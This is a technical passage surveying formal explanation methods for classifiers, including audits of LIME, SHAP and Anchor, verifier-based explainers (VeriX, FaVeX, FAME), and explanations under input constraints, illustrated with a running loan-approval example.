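On four of the five datasets, repairs took less than half a second on average, about as long as LIME took to produce an explanation. On the german data, repairs took 8.26 seconds and finding a smallest explanation took 63 seconds. For most of these models, speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer LIME, SHAP and Anchor. A better reason is that they can explain a classifier that the user can run but not inspect.

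### What the heuristics promise

The best defence of the three heuristics is that none of them guarantees sufficiency. LIME and SHAP measure importance, and a feature can be important without belonging to any set that forces the class. Ignatiev's 2020 paper calls the insufficient explanations "incorrect", but this faults LIME and SHAP for lacking a property they were not claimed to have.

Anchor does make a claim about inputs other than the one it explains. Its rule must have high precision, meaning that the classifier must assign the predicted class to a large share of the inputs that fit the rule, under some sampling distribution. The default threshold is 0.95, so a rule can meet it even if the classifier assigns one in twenty of these inputs to another class. A single counterexample shows that the rule is not sufficient, but not that its precision is low.

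Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, therefore tested Anchor by the measure it uses itself, the precision of its rules. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, because such a network translates exactly into propositional logic. A model counter, a program that counts the solutions of a formula, estimates how many inputs fit the rule and how many of those receive the predicted class. In the loan example, four inputs fit the rule "steady income" and the bank approves three of them, so the precision is 0.75.

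They tested 300 inputs from each of three datasets. They also repeated the count near the original input, allowing at most half of the features outside the rule to change. The table shows the average precision that Ignatiev reports.

| Dataset | Anchor's estimate | Count over all inputs | Count near the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

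These gaps may partly reflect a difference in weighting. The count gives every combination of features equal weight, whereas Anchor's sampling distribution need not. If only 1% of the bank's applicants with a steady income have no guarantor and are in arrears, the rule "steady income" has a precision of 0.99 among real applicants, although the equal count gives 0.75. The experiment does not separate the effect of weighting from errors in Anchor's estimates.

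The counts are also approximate. With the settings Narodytska and colleagues used, the counter guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true one, with a probability of at least 80%. In theory, Anchor's estimates could therefore be right. The researchers rely instead on earlier tests, in which the counter's error was about 4%.

Some counterexamples in the 2019 audit may also be inputs that never occur. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024) observes that explainers implicitly treat features as independent, whether they use a sample or the whole feature space. Ignatiev acknowledges that his negative results assume an explanation must hold over the entire feature space. The toad, however, is a real animal in the dataset, so this objection does not apply to it.

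The audit shows that the features LIME, SHAP and Anchor pick usually do not guarantee the decision. This matters most for Anchor, because users can easily read its rules, which have the form "if these features, then this class", as guarantees. The audit doesn't show that LIME and SHAP measure importance badly, or how often Anchor's rules fail in practice.

### Shapley values and irrelevant features

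Marques-Silva and other critics also object to Shapley values themselves, even when calculated exactly, because a feature in no abductive explanation can outrank a feature that is in one. To see how this can happen with the loan classifier, suppose half of all applicants have a guarantor, half have a clean record and 90% have a steady income, independently of each other. The bank approves applicant 011, who has no guarantor, and the only abductive explanation is {2,3}.

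| Feature of applicant 011 | Shapley value | In an abductive explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | −0.14 | no |
| Steady income | 0.06 | yes |
| No arrears | 0.36 | yes |

SHAP's standard plots rank features by absolute SHAP value, so they would put the missing guarantor above the steady income. But the missing guarantor did not help secure the approval, and the applicant would not have received the loan without the steady income.

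An applicant who asks what the approval depended on needs to hear about the steady income, and the usual SHAP ranking draws attention away from it. The scores are still correct for a different question. Not having a guarantor does lower an applicant's chance of approval if the bank knows nothing else, and a steady income reveals little when nearly everyone has one. The minus sign also shows that the missing guarantor counted against approval, so a ranking by signed values would put it last.

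Feature importance scores can also be computed from a list of exact explanations, as Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) note in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*. A simple score would be the share of abductive explanations that contain the feature. For applicant 011, this gives 0 for the guarantor and 1 for each of the other two features. Such scores require listing the explanations first, and there can be far too many to list.

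### Checking the exact explainer

The audit is only as reliable as the exact explainer it uses as a standard. Its main finding is fairly safe, because Z3 provides a counterexample for each insufficient explanation, which anyone can check by running the XGBoost model on it. A verdict of "sufficient" requires more trust. Ignatiev notes that solvers of this type can produce a checkable proof for each explanation. But as with neural networks, such a proof covers only the exact formula, while XGBoost uses floating-point arithmetic.

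One can also prove the explainer itself correct, once and for all. Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) did this in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* for monotonic classifiers, whose class never falls when a feature's value rises. They started from the algorithms in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021). These algorithms check each set of features by running the classifier twice, first with the free features at their lowest values and then at their highest, so they need no solver or formula.

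Hurault and Marques-Silva proved the algorithms correct in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. They also proved that the algorithms work for a larger family of classifiers, which they call stable. They then extracted executable code from the proofs and used it to compute explanations. In *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025) listed explanations instead of computing single ones, again for monotonic classifiers.

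A proof about an algorithm does not cover everything needed to run it. The user still has to trust Coq's proof checker, the translation of the proof into code, the compiler and the program that runs the classifier. The user may also have to trust the arithmetic. The unfinished project *random forest fxai* takes the same approach to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Its extracted program uses the floating-point numbers built into the programming language OCaml, so it also depends on OCaml's implementation of them.

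The proof also assumes that the classifier is monotonic. Suppose the bank starts refusing applicant 101 but changes no other decisions. The classifier is no longer monotonic, because 100 gets the loan and 101 does not. If the algorithm tests the features of applicant 111 in the order 3, 2, 1, it first compares 110 with 111 and then 100 with 111. The bank approves all of these, so the algorithm frees features 3 and 2 and returns {1}, the guarantor. This explanation is false, because applicant 101 also has a guarantor and is refused.

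One can often confirm that a simple scoring rule is monotonic by inspection, but a neural network needs a separate analysis. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* uses a mixed-integer solver to compute lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails. Even if that share is small, the Coq proof does not apply, because a single exception, such as applicant 101, can make an explanation false.

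## VeriX, FaVeX and FAME: explaining networks with a verifier that may not answer

The deletion algorithm returns a sufficient and minimal explanation if the verifier answers every query correctly. When the classifier is a large neural network, the verifier returns "unknown" for many queries. VeriX, FaVeX and FAME explain networks using such a verifier, and differ mainly in how they treat features whose queries it cannot answer.

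### Explanations within a distance

All three methods consider only inputs close to the one they explain. A set of features is sufficient within a distance ε if the class stays the same whenever these features keep their values and each of the others changes by at most ε. The explainer tests a set with a local robustness query in which only the other features can vary, so it can use any robustness verifier. If the classifier is locally robust at ε, the empty set is already sufficient, so no feature needs to keep its value.

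The explanation can depend heavily on ε. Take the network for the loan rule,

y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x3)

and suppose that the bank approves scores of at least 0.5 and that the features can also take fractional values between 0 and 1. The explanations for applicant 111 are then as follows.

| ε | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | the empty set |
| 0.7 | {1}, {2} and {3} |
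| 1 | {1} and {2,3} |

At ε = 0.7, no feature can fall below 0.3. If x2 stays at 1, the lowest possible score is 1 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the steady income is sufficient. At ε = 1 it is not sufficient, because applicant 010 scores 0. A set that is sufficient at one distance is also sufficient at every smaller one but may not be sufficient at a larger one, so such an explanation means little without its ε. In the FaVeX experiments on handwritten digits, ε is at most 0.25 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), so the guarantee doesn't cover images in which a black pixel turns white.

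### VeriX and the two halves of its guarantee

*VeriX* (2022; NeurIPS 2023), by Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, applies the deletion algorithm to image classifiers, with Marabou as the verifier. The paper proves that a sound verifier yields a set sufficient within ε. If the verifier is also complete, the set is minimal. The paper calls such a set "optimal", though a smaller sufficient set may exist.

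Applicant 111 shows how an incomplete or unsound verifier affects the explanation. If the algorithm tests the features in the order 3, 2, 1 and the verifier times out on feature 3, the explanation is {1,3}, which is sufficient but redundant because {1} is enough. If the verifier answers a false "yes" to letting features 1 and 2 vary together, the explanation is {3}, the clean record. That is not sufficient, because applicant 001 also has a clean record but is classified differently. Correct answers to later queries cannot repair this error, since the algorithm never reconsiders a feature it has freed.

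An insufficient explanation is worse than a redundant one but easier to detect. A single query to another verifier can test whether the final set is sufficient, while testing whether it is minimal takes one query for each feature in the set. Sufficiency is worth checking because the 2023 version of Marabou produced 29 false proofs on SoundnessBench.

VeriX is slow with complete verification, so its developers also tried an incomplete verifier. Explaining one MNIST digit with complete verification took an average of 161 seconds for a small fully connected network and 4,957 seconds for a small convolutional one. One explanation for a convolutional traffic-sign classifier took about three and a half hours. When the developers replaced the complete search with CROWN's linear bounds, they explained a digit in about half an hour on a network with 50,960 ReLUs. These explanations were visibly larger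 than those from complete verification, as the theorem allows, but still sufficient.

Even with a complete verifier, the explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm tests the pixels, so it is not unique. *VeriX* tests random orders on a traffic sign and a handwritten 0. No pixel appeared in all six explanations of the sign, or in all eight of the digit. The method therefore measures how much changing each pixel affects the network's confidence, and tries to free the least influential pixels first. In tests on ten digits, this order almost always gave a smaller explanation than a random order.

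Its 2024 successor, VeriX+, uses binary search to reduce the number of queries. It checks whether it can free half of the remaining features at once and, if not, splits that half again. This gives the same result as testing the features one by one in the same order, but a large block of irrelevant pixels may need only one query.

### FaVeX: invariants, counterfactuals and unknowns

An explanation from VeriX with a time limit mixes two kinds of features. For some, the verifier found a counterexample, and for others it merely ran out of time. FaVeX, developed by De Palma and colleagues, separates them by dividing the features into three sets:

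- The invariants, R, are features that the verifier has proved can vary.
- The counterfactuals, C, are features for which it found a counterexample.
- The unknowns, U, are features for which it reached no answer.

The explanation is C and U together. FaVeX lets an unknown feature vary along with the invariants in later queries, whereas the standard procedure holds it at its original value. Letting it vary enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find.

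Definition 3 in the paper states what the three sets should satisfy for a given verifier:

1. The verifier proves that the class cannot change when only R varies, but does not prove this when any one feature from C or U varies as well.
2. The verifier returns "unknown" when R and U vary together.
3. The verifier finds a counterexample when R, U and any one feature from C vary together.

The first condition makes the explanation sufficient if the verifier is sound. The definition is relative to a verifier, so a longer time limit can change which explanations meet it. By Lemma 4, an explanation that meets the definition for a complete verifier is minimal in the ordinary sense. A complete verifier never returns "unknown", so U is empty and every feature in the explanation has a counterexample. The second condition must be ignored when U is empty, because it would require the verifier to return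 "unknown" on the same query where the first condition requires "yes".

The loan classifier shows how the two procedures differ. Suppose the features come in the order 2, 1, 3, and the verifier cannot prove in time that {1,3} or {1} is sufficient, but can answer every other query.

| Feature tested | Held in the standard procedure | Result | Held in FaVeX | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {1,3} | timeout, keep | {1,3} | timeout, unknown |
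| 1 | {2,3} | proof, free | {3} | 001, counterfactual |
| 3 | {2} | 010, keep | {1} | timeout, unknown |

The standard procedure returns {2,3}. FaVeX returns all three features, with the guarantor as the only counterfactual. This larger set looks like a weaker explanation, but its division into counterfactuals and unknowns adds information. If no counterexample exists when only the invariants and unknowns vary, the counterfactuals alone are sufficient, and by the third condition none of them is redundant. Here {1} is a minimal explanation, although the verifier could not prove it. If a counterexample does exist and the verifier failed to find it, the counterfactuals alone are not sufficient. They are therefore a candidate for a minimal explanation, which a stronger verifier could confirm or reject with one query.

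### The nine-feature example

De Palma and colleagues illustrate their definition with a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. They set ε to 0.6, and the explainer tests the features in order.

| Feature | Standard procedure | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proof, free | invariant |
| 6 | counterexample, keep | counterfactual |
| 7 | timeout, keep | unknown |
| 8 | proof, free | counterfactual |
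| 9 | timeout, keep | counterfactual |

The standard explanation is {6,7,9}, and the new one is {6,7,8,9}. Letting feature 7 vary allowed the verifier to find a counterexample for feature 9 instead of timing out, but it also added feature 8 to the explanation.

This result appears to conflict with Definition 3. The first condition requires that the verifier cannot prove robustness when the invariants and one more feature from the explanation vary. The invariants are features 1 to 5, and the standard run proved robustness when these features and feature 8 vary. The loan example has the same problem, since the standard run proved that feature 1 can vary on its own.

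The conflict arises because FaVeX tests feature 8 only with feature 7 also varying. De Palma and colleagues claim in Theorem 5 that the algorithm always returns an explanation that meets the definition, but their proof asserts only that the conditions hold "by construction" and does not consider this case. The explanation is still sufficient, because the verifier proved that features 1 to 5 can vary together, but the claim that the set of invariants cannot grow is false here. One could restore that guarantee by testing every feature in the explanation again with only the invariants varying, but this would bring back many of the slow queries that FaVeX avoids.

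The treatment of unknowns also makes the order of testing more important. After the first timeout, every query lets the unknown feature vary, so a "yes" would also prove that the unknown feature can vary. The verifier has already failed to prove this over a smaller region, so it is unlikely to succeed over a larger one. FaVeX will therefore rarely free any features after its first unknown, so it needs to start with the features that it can free.

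It finds such an order by computing, for each feature, a lower bound on the predicted class's lead when only that feature varies, and starts with the features that have the highest bounds. VeriX+ ranks features similarly, but it uses only the predicted class's score, not its lead over the other classes.

### FaVeX on larger networks

De Palma and colleagues compared the standard definition with their own on convolutional networks trained for robustness with earlier researchers' methods. The larger architecture has seven layers and about 230,000 ReLUs for colour photographs, and somewhat fewer ReLUs for the smaller MNIST images. Each query had a 60-second limit. The table gives averages over three images for the seven-layer networks and ten for the three-layer ones. In each pair, the result for the standard definition comes first.

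| Network and data | Features in explanation | Counterfactuals | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers, MNIST | 452 / 457 | 0 / 207 | 14,318 / 4,447 |
| 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | 731 / 733 | 0 / 467 | 25,487 / 6,533 |
| 3 layers, MNIST | 248 / 255 | 0 / 160 | 2,690 / 613 |
| 3 layers, CIFAR-10 | 461 / 462 | 0 / 210 | 8,984 / 1,151 |

Under the standard definition, the verifier spent about four hours on each MNIST image and found no counterexamples. The explanation covers 58% of the 784 pixels, and readers can't tell which of those pixels matter and which were too hard to check. The new definition gives a slightly larger set in less than a third of the time, and 207 of its pixels have counterexamples. De Palma and colleagues show that, for one digit, the counterfactual pixels trace a recognisable change into another digit.

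Which pixels become counterfactuals depends partly on the order in which they are tested, so De Palma and colleagues are mistaken to read the counterfactuals as the most important pixels. Each unknown enlarges the region for all later queries, so pixels tested late are more likely to produce a counterexample. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, FaVeX found 467 counterfactuals among the explanation's 733 features with one of its own orders and 513 among 729 with the other. With VeriX's order it found 729, but the explanation grew to 945 features, so more counterfactuals do not always mean a better explanation.

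FaVeX also includes several techniques that speed up the search for explanations under either definition. Like VeriX+, it first tries to free whole batches of features, but it gives these queries only a tenth of the usual time. Once a single feature fails, it tests the rest one at a time, because large batches of free features are by then unlikely. It starts each search for a counterexample where the previous search ended and changes only the newly added feature. If that point was already close to a change of class, changing one more feature may be enough.

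On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, these techniques cut the average time to compute a standard explanation from 477 seconds with binary search to 30 seconds, without changing its average size. Most of the gain came from the new search for counterexamples. FaVeX can also reuse the verifier's splits from the previous query. This helped on the traffic-sign network but not on the convolutional ones, which have so many ReLUs to choose from that a split that helps with one query seldom helps with the next.

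### FAME: freeing many features at once

The order of testing matters in VeriX and FaVeX because they build up the set of free features step by step. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that it is unsound to avoid this by testing every feature separately, in parallel, and then freeing all those that pass. The bank would still approve applicant 111 without the guarantor, since {2,3} is sufficient, or without the steady income, since {1,3} is sufficient. If the explainer frees both features, only the clean record remains fixed, and the bank refuses 001.

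Fixing features in parallel is safe, however. If freeing one more feature produces a counterexample, that counterexample stays in the region no matter how many other features the explainer frees later. For example, once the explainer has freed the guarantor, it can test the income and the clean record at the same time and fix both.

Boumazouza and colleagues' method, FAME, frees features in batches by adding up the most that each one could contribute to a change of class. It uses CROWN to compute, for each rival class i, a linear function that is never below the rival's lead over the predicted class c:

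f_i(x′) − f_c(x′) ≤ W_i · x′ + w_i.

Let b_i be the value of the right-hand side at the original input x, and let feature j range from l_j to u_j. If its weight W_ij is positive, letting it vary can raise the right-hand side by at most c_ij = W_ij(u_j − x_j). If the weight is negative, the maximum is c_ij = W_ij(l_j − x_j), which is also positive or zero. The batch certificate for a set A of features is

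Φ(A) = max over i ≠ c of (b_i + the sum of c_ij over all j in A).

If Φ(A) is 0 or less, no other class can score higher than the predicted class while the features in A vary, so the explainer can free them all. The features' contributions to Φ(A) add up because the bound is linear. The bound holds for the whole region, so it already accounts for any interaction between features in the network.

For the loan network at ε = 1, the class changes if 0.5 − y1 rises above 0. Replacing each ReLU with its upper line gives

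0.5 − y1 ≤ 1.5 − x1 − 0.5x2 − 0.5x3.

At 111 the right-hand side is −0.5, so the freed features can contribute at most 0.5 in total. The guarantor contributes 1, and each of the other two features contributes 0.5. The certificate therefore rejects the unsafe pair {1,2}. It also rejects {2,3}, which is safe to free because the guarantor alone is sufficient, since the bound is too loose. It can free only one feature, either the income or the clean record.

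### The knapsack step and tighter bounds

Finding the largest batch is a knapsack problem in which the goal is to fit as many features as possible. For each rival class i, feature j takes up c_ij of the capacity −b_i. If there is only one rival, taking the features with the smallest c_ij first gives the largest batch. The problem is NP-hard with more rivals, so FAME greedily picks the feature whose largest share of any capacity is smallest.

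In Boumazouza and colleagues' example, the capacities for two rival classes are 10 and 20, and three features have these costs.

| Feature | Cost for rival 1 | Cost for rival 2 | Largest share of a capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The rule picks C and then A, which together use 5 of the first capacity and 11 of the second. B no longer fits, because it would raise the first total to 12. On the networks tested, a single round with this rule freed at most nine fewer features on average than an exact solver, and ran about 9 to 13 times as fast.

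A single round often frees few features because the bounds have to hold while every feature varies. FAME therefore computes bounds for regions in which at most m features can change at once, tries different values of m, and keeps the largest batch it can certify. It then computes new bounds with this batch free and repeats until it can't free any more features this way. Finally, it tests the remaining features one by one with CROWN. In the loan example, suppose the first batch contains only the clean record. When FAME tests the income next, the guarantor stays at 1, so neither ReLU's input can be positive and the bounds become exact. FAME frees the income and returns {1}.

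Boumazouza and colleagues' claim that FAME removes the need for an order of testing is true only of the batches, because the final tests still go through the features in some order.

### How far FAME is from minimal

FAME's result is minimal only relative to CROWN, because it stops when CROWN cannot free any other single feature. A complete verifier might free more. To measure the gap, Boumazouza and colleagues use adversarial attacks to find features that must stay, then run VeriX+ on those still in doubt. The table shows the average number of features in the explanation, followed by the time in seconds, for VeriX+ alone, FAME alone and the combination.

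| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ | Features in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 / 13.9 | 225 / 8.8 | 224 / 13.7 | 44 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 / 56.7 | 122 / 5.6 | 114 / 33.8 | 104 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 / 56.2 | 333 / 5.3 | 333 / 9.3 | 12 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 / 185.0 | 322 / 7.4 | 322 / 138.1 | 220 |

FAME's explanations were much closer to minimal than the average distances Boumazouza and colleagues report, which are 44.21 features for the first network and 104.09 for the second. These figures match the number of features still in doubt before VeriX+ runs, so they are upper limits on the distance. VeriX+ then removed only 0.73 and 8.56 features on average.

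On three of the four networks, FAME produced smaller explanations than VeriX+, even though only VeriX+ guarantees minimality. This is possible because a minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one. But Boumazouza and colleagues' claim that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations is wrong for the fully connected traffic-sign network, where its explanations had about 20 more features. A single round of batch freeing gave an average of only 243 features on that network, so the repeated rounds seem, oddly, to have made the explanations larger.

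All four networks are also very small, with 20 ReLUs each. The harder test was a residual network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, on which VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. With ε at 2/255, one round of FAME freed about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. Boumazouza and colleagues report that the full method, including the final tests, freed an average of 241. The final tests cannot reduce the number of freed pixels, so the two averages probably cover different sets of images. Since no complete verifier finished on this network, it is unknown how far FAME's explanations are from minimal.

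### Explaining a smaller network first

Shahaf Bassan and colleagues published another approach, abstraction and refinement, in 2025. They replace the network with a much smaller one, which is faster to query and built so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If the small network is too coarse to prove that a set is sufficient, they enlarge it in steps and query again. A counterexample for the small network doesn't prove that the set is insufficient for the original, because it may not change the original's class. Proving minimality therefore still depends on queries about larger networks, where the verifier is most likely to run out of time.

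## Explanations restricted to inputs that can occur

VeriX, FaVeX and FAME narrow the input domain to inputs close to the one they explain. Other researchers narrow it by leaving out combinations of features that never occur. An explanation that has to hold for every combination may include some features only to exclude those that never occur. Suppose a hospital's program books a scan for every patient whose record lists both "female" and "pregnant". If the explanation for a booking also has to hold for records that list "male" and "pregnant", it needs both entries. If no such records occur and they are left out, "pregnant" is enough.

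### What a constraint changes

A constraint is a condition that every possible input meets. Suppose every applicant in the loan example has a guarantor or a steady income. Then applicants 000 and 001 cannot occur, which leaves six inputs.

For applicant 111, the minimal sufficient sets used to be {1} and {2,3}. The second set had to include steady income because the bank refuses applicant 001, who has a clean record. Without 001, the applicants with a clean record are 011, 101 and 111, and the bank approves them all. So {3} is now sufficient, and {2,3} is no longer minimal.

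Without the constraint, the contrastive explanations were {1,2} and {1,3}. Changing features 1 and 2 gives 001, which cannot occur, so only {1,3} remains. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that if an explainer ignores constraints, its abductive explanations may be longer than necessary and its contrastive ones may rely on impossible inputs. They also report that LIME, SHAP and Anchor can score much better in an audit that excludes impossible combinations.

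*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) treats the classifier as a function that is undefined on impossible inputs. Existing tools need a class for every input, so Gorji and Rubin assign each impossible input the class they want to explain, so that it can never be a counterexample. In the loan example, the formula for approval becomes "if x1 or x2, then the bank approves". This simplifies to x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3, which is false only for applicant 010. Its prime implicants are x1, ¬x2 and x3, and applicant 111 satisfies x1 and x3. Giving impossible inputs the opposite class produces the longest explanations, because each one must then exclude every impossible input.

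Gorji and Rubin prove that every explanation over the whole feature space contains one that is sufficient under the constraints. Constraints therefore never make the shortest explanation longer, but they can increase the number of explanations. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise wins for crosses in tic-tac-toe and explained its decision on a board with crosses along the top row and noughts in the two bottom corners. The decision had 8 explanations without constraints, 11 once no square could hold both symbols, and 46 once crosses moved first and the players took turns. One of the 46 consists of a nought in the bottom right corner and empty squares in the centre, the middle of the right column and the middle of the bottom row. In a finished game this implies that crosses won, but the explanation includes none of the three crosses in the winning row.

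The prime implicant ¬x2 is just as odd. Applicant 100 has a guarantor, no steady income and some arrears, and the bank approves the loan. Under the constraint, "no steady income" is a sufficient and minimal explanation for this approval, since anyone without one must have a guarantor. The deletion algorithm returns this explanation if it tests the features in the order 1, 2, 3.

### Coverage

In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Martin Cooper and Leila Amgoud call such explanations superfluous and remove them by comparing the coverage of explanations. The coverage of a set of features is the set of possible inputs that agree with the explained input on those features. For applicant 100, "no steady income" and "guarantor" are both sufficient, but "no steady income" covers only 100 and 101, while "guarantor" also covers 110 and 111 and so explains more.

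Cooper and Amgoud define three kinds of explanation:

- A coverage-based explanation is a sufficient set whose coverage is not strictly contained in that of another sufficient set.
- A minimal coverage-based explanation is one from which no feature can be dropped without losing this status.
- Preferred explanations are minimal coverage-based explanations, with only one kept from each group that has the same coverage.

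The table shows how they work for applicant 111 under three different constraints.

| Constraint | Minimal sufficient sets | Coverage | Minimal coverage-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a guarantor or an income | {1} | 100, 101, 110, 111 | yes |
| | {3} | 011, 101, 111 | yes |
| Anyone with a guarantor also has an income and a clean record | {1} | 111 | no |
| | {2,3} | 011, 111 | yes |
| People have a guarantor exactly if they have an income and a clean record | {1} | 111 | yes |
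| | {2,3} | 111 | yes |

Under the last constraint, {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} are also coverage-based, because they cover 111 too, but they are not minimal. A preferred explainer returns either {1} or {2,3}.

Coverage can greatly reduce the number of explanations. Suppose a bank's computer approves anyone with an "eligible" mark, and staff give the mark to exactly those applicants who meet at least ten of twenty criteria. For someone who meets all twenty, the mark is a minimal sufficient set, and so is any group of ten criteria, so there are 184,757 such sets. The mark covers every eligible applicant and is the only coverage-based explanation.

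Under the second constraint in the table, the larger set, {2,3}, has greater coverage. Gorji and Rubin considered requiring the greatest possible coverage but decided against it because it can eliminate shorter explanations. Their example is a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. For one patient, two explanations contain the same motor response and pupil reaction. One adds that the patient is in the youngest of seven age groups, and the other adds that the patient is in neither of the two oldest. The first has three conditions and the second four, but the second applies to more patients. Greater coverage seems preferable here because both explanations use the same three features, and the difference in length comes from coding each age group as a separate yes-or-no variable.

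Coverage cannot show which features a classifier uses if some of them always occur together. Suppose a classifier uses only feature a, and feature b has the same value as a in every possible input. Then {a} and {b} have the same coverage, and a preferred explainer may return {b}. If a is a protected characteristic, such as an applicant's sex, and b looks harmless, the explanation can conceal that the classifier uses a.

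### The cost of comparing coverage

To find a coverage-based explanation, Cooper and Amgoud start with all the features and repeatedly look for a sufficient set with strictly greater coverage. Each new set fixes fewer of the applicant's values, so there are at most as many rounds as features. For applicant 100, the search might start with {1,2,3}, which fixes all three values. It might then move to {2}, which fixes the missing income and, through the constraint, the guarantor, and then to {1}, which fixes only the guarantor.

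Each round is computationally hard because confirming that a set is coverage-based requires showing that every set with greater coverage has a counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem is complete for Π₂ᴾ, the counterpart of Σ₂ᴾ, which is the class that contains the search for a smallest explanation. The table compares the computation required for n features. The last two rows apply if the explainer checks only a sample of m inputs.

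| Explanation | Cost of testing a given set | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient set | at most n + 1 solver queries | about n solver queries |
| Coverage-based, of any of the three kinds | Π₂ᴾ-complete | up to n such tests, plus 2n solver queries for the minimal and preferred kinds |
| Minimal sufficient set in a sample | proportional to mn² | proportional to mn² |
| Coverage-based in a sample | proportional to m²n | proportional to m²n² |

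With 1,000 past applicants and 20 features, m²n² is 400 million, which is a manageable number of steps for an ordinary computer.

Cooper and Amgoud also compare the explanations by seven formal properties. All the kinds in the next table have three of these: an explanation always exists, is never empty, and never contradicts the constraints. The kinds differ in the other four properties.

| Property | Minimal sufficient set | Coverage-based | Minimal coverage-based | Preferred | Preferred, from a sample |
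|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature is redundant | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Explanations for different classes never fit the same possible input | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| No explanation is a special case of another | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No two explanations have the same coverage | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The minimal sufficient sets in this table take the constraints into account. Cooper and Amgoud say that ordinary abductive explanations, which ignore constraints, also have no redundant features. This is wrong by their own definition, which covers only possible inputs. If everyone has a guarantor or an income, the income in {2,3} is redundant for applicant 111.

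### Constraints learned from data

Yu and colleagues extract the constraints from the training data. They remove the class, treat one feature as the class, and use a solver to list short if-then rules that predict one of its values without error in the data. They repeat this for the other values and features. Many of these rules never shorten an explanation, so users can limit the running time or the number and length of the rules, or require a minimum number of records to support each rule.

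An example of the method uses six simplified records from an income dataset. A classifier predicts that a married salesman with a high-school education earns at least $50,000. The only explanation consists of his education, occupation, marital status and relationship, which is "husband". One extracted rule is that husbands are married, so the explanation no longer needs his marital status.

That rule is true by definition, but others may hold only by chance. For example, everyone with a master's degree in the same six records is a woman. Yu and colleagues assume that the data are trustworthy, but even accurate records can be incomplete. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants lacks both a guarantor and an income, up to 0.3% of future applicants could still lack both, at the 95% confidence level.

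A false constraint can make an explanation fail on a real input. Suppose the bank's software infers from past records that everyone has a guarantor or an income, and explains the approval of applicant 111 by the clean record alone. The bank then refuses a loan to applicant 001, who has a clean record but neither a guarantor nor an income. The solver's proof is still correct, because it shows only that a clean record is enough if the constraint holds. Records can also violate a constraint that is true of people. For example, a typing error can produce a record of a pregnant man, which the hospital's program will classify like any other record.

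Leaving out a true constraint is much less harmful. The domain is then larger than necessary, so the explanation may contain redundant features, but it is still sufficient for every possible input. To guarantee soundness, an explainer should therefore use only constraints that are certain, such as the rule that each patient belongs to exactly one age group.

Yu and colleagues address this problem by reporting which rules an explanation depends on, so that a person can check them. In the loan example, the explanation would be "no arrears, given that every applicant has a guarantor or a steady income". A loan officer may well know that some applicants have neither.

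### When the domain is a sample

The extreme case is to check explanations only against a sample. Cooper and Amgoud point out that this is equivalent to a constraint that allows only the inputs in the sample. Explanations for different classes can then contradict each other, because the same input can fit both.

Amgoud and colleagues prove that an explainer cannot rule out such clashes if it always returns an explanation and returns only minimal ones. An example with just four past loan applicants shows why.

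| Applicant | Class | Only minimal explanation in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | approve | guarantor |
| 011 | approve | steady income and no arrears |
| 010 | refuse | no guarantor and arrears |
| 001 | refuse | no steady income |

Applicant 110 differs from the refused applicant 010 only in having a guarantor, so the explanation for 110 must include the guarantor and needs nothing else. Similarly, 001 differs from the approved applicant 011 only in lacking a steady income, so the explanation for 001 must include that lack and needs nothing else. The explainer has no other choice for either applicant, yet both explanations fit 101, who has a guarantor but no steady income.

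Minimal explanations also change as the sample grows. Suppose the sample contains only two applicants, 111, approved by the bank, and 000, refused. Each of the three features is then a minimal explanation for 111. After the bank refuses 010 and 001, neither the income nor the clean record suffices alone, and {2,3} becomes a minimal explanation. Amgoud and colleagues prove that an explainer that always gives valid, minimal answers can guarantee neither that a larger sample will never remove an explanation nor that it will never add one.

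To rule out clashes, they propose the "irrefutable explainer", which keeps only explanations that clash with no valid explanation for an input of another class. For applicant 110 in the table, the shortest such explanation is "guarantor and steady income". It includes steady income only to prevent a clash with "no steady income".

Such additions can make explanations very long. Amgoud and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. In the sample, milk alone is a minimal explanation for why the antelope is a mammal, and feathers alone is one for why the crow is a bird. These explanations clash because an imaginary animal could have both milk and feathers. One irrefutable explanation for the antelope has 14 features, including its tail and its lack of venom, and dropping any of them would allow a clash.

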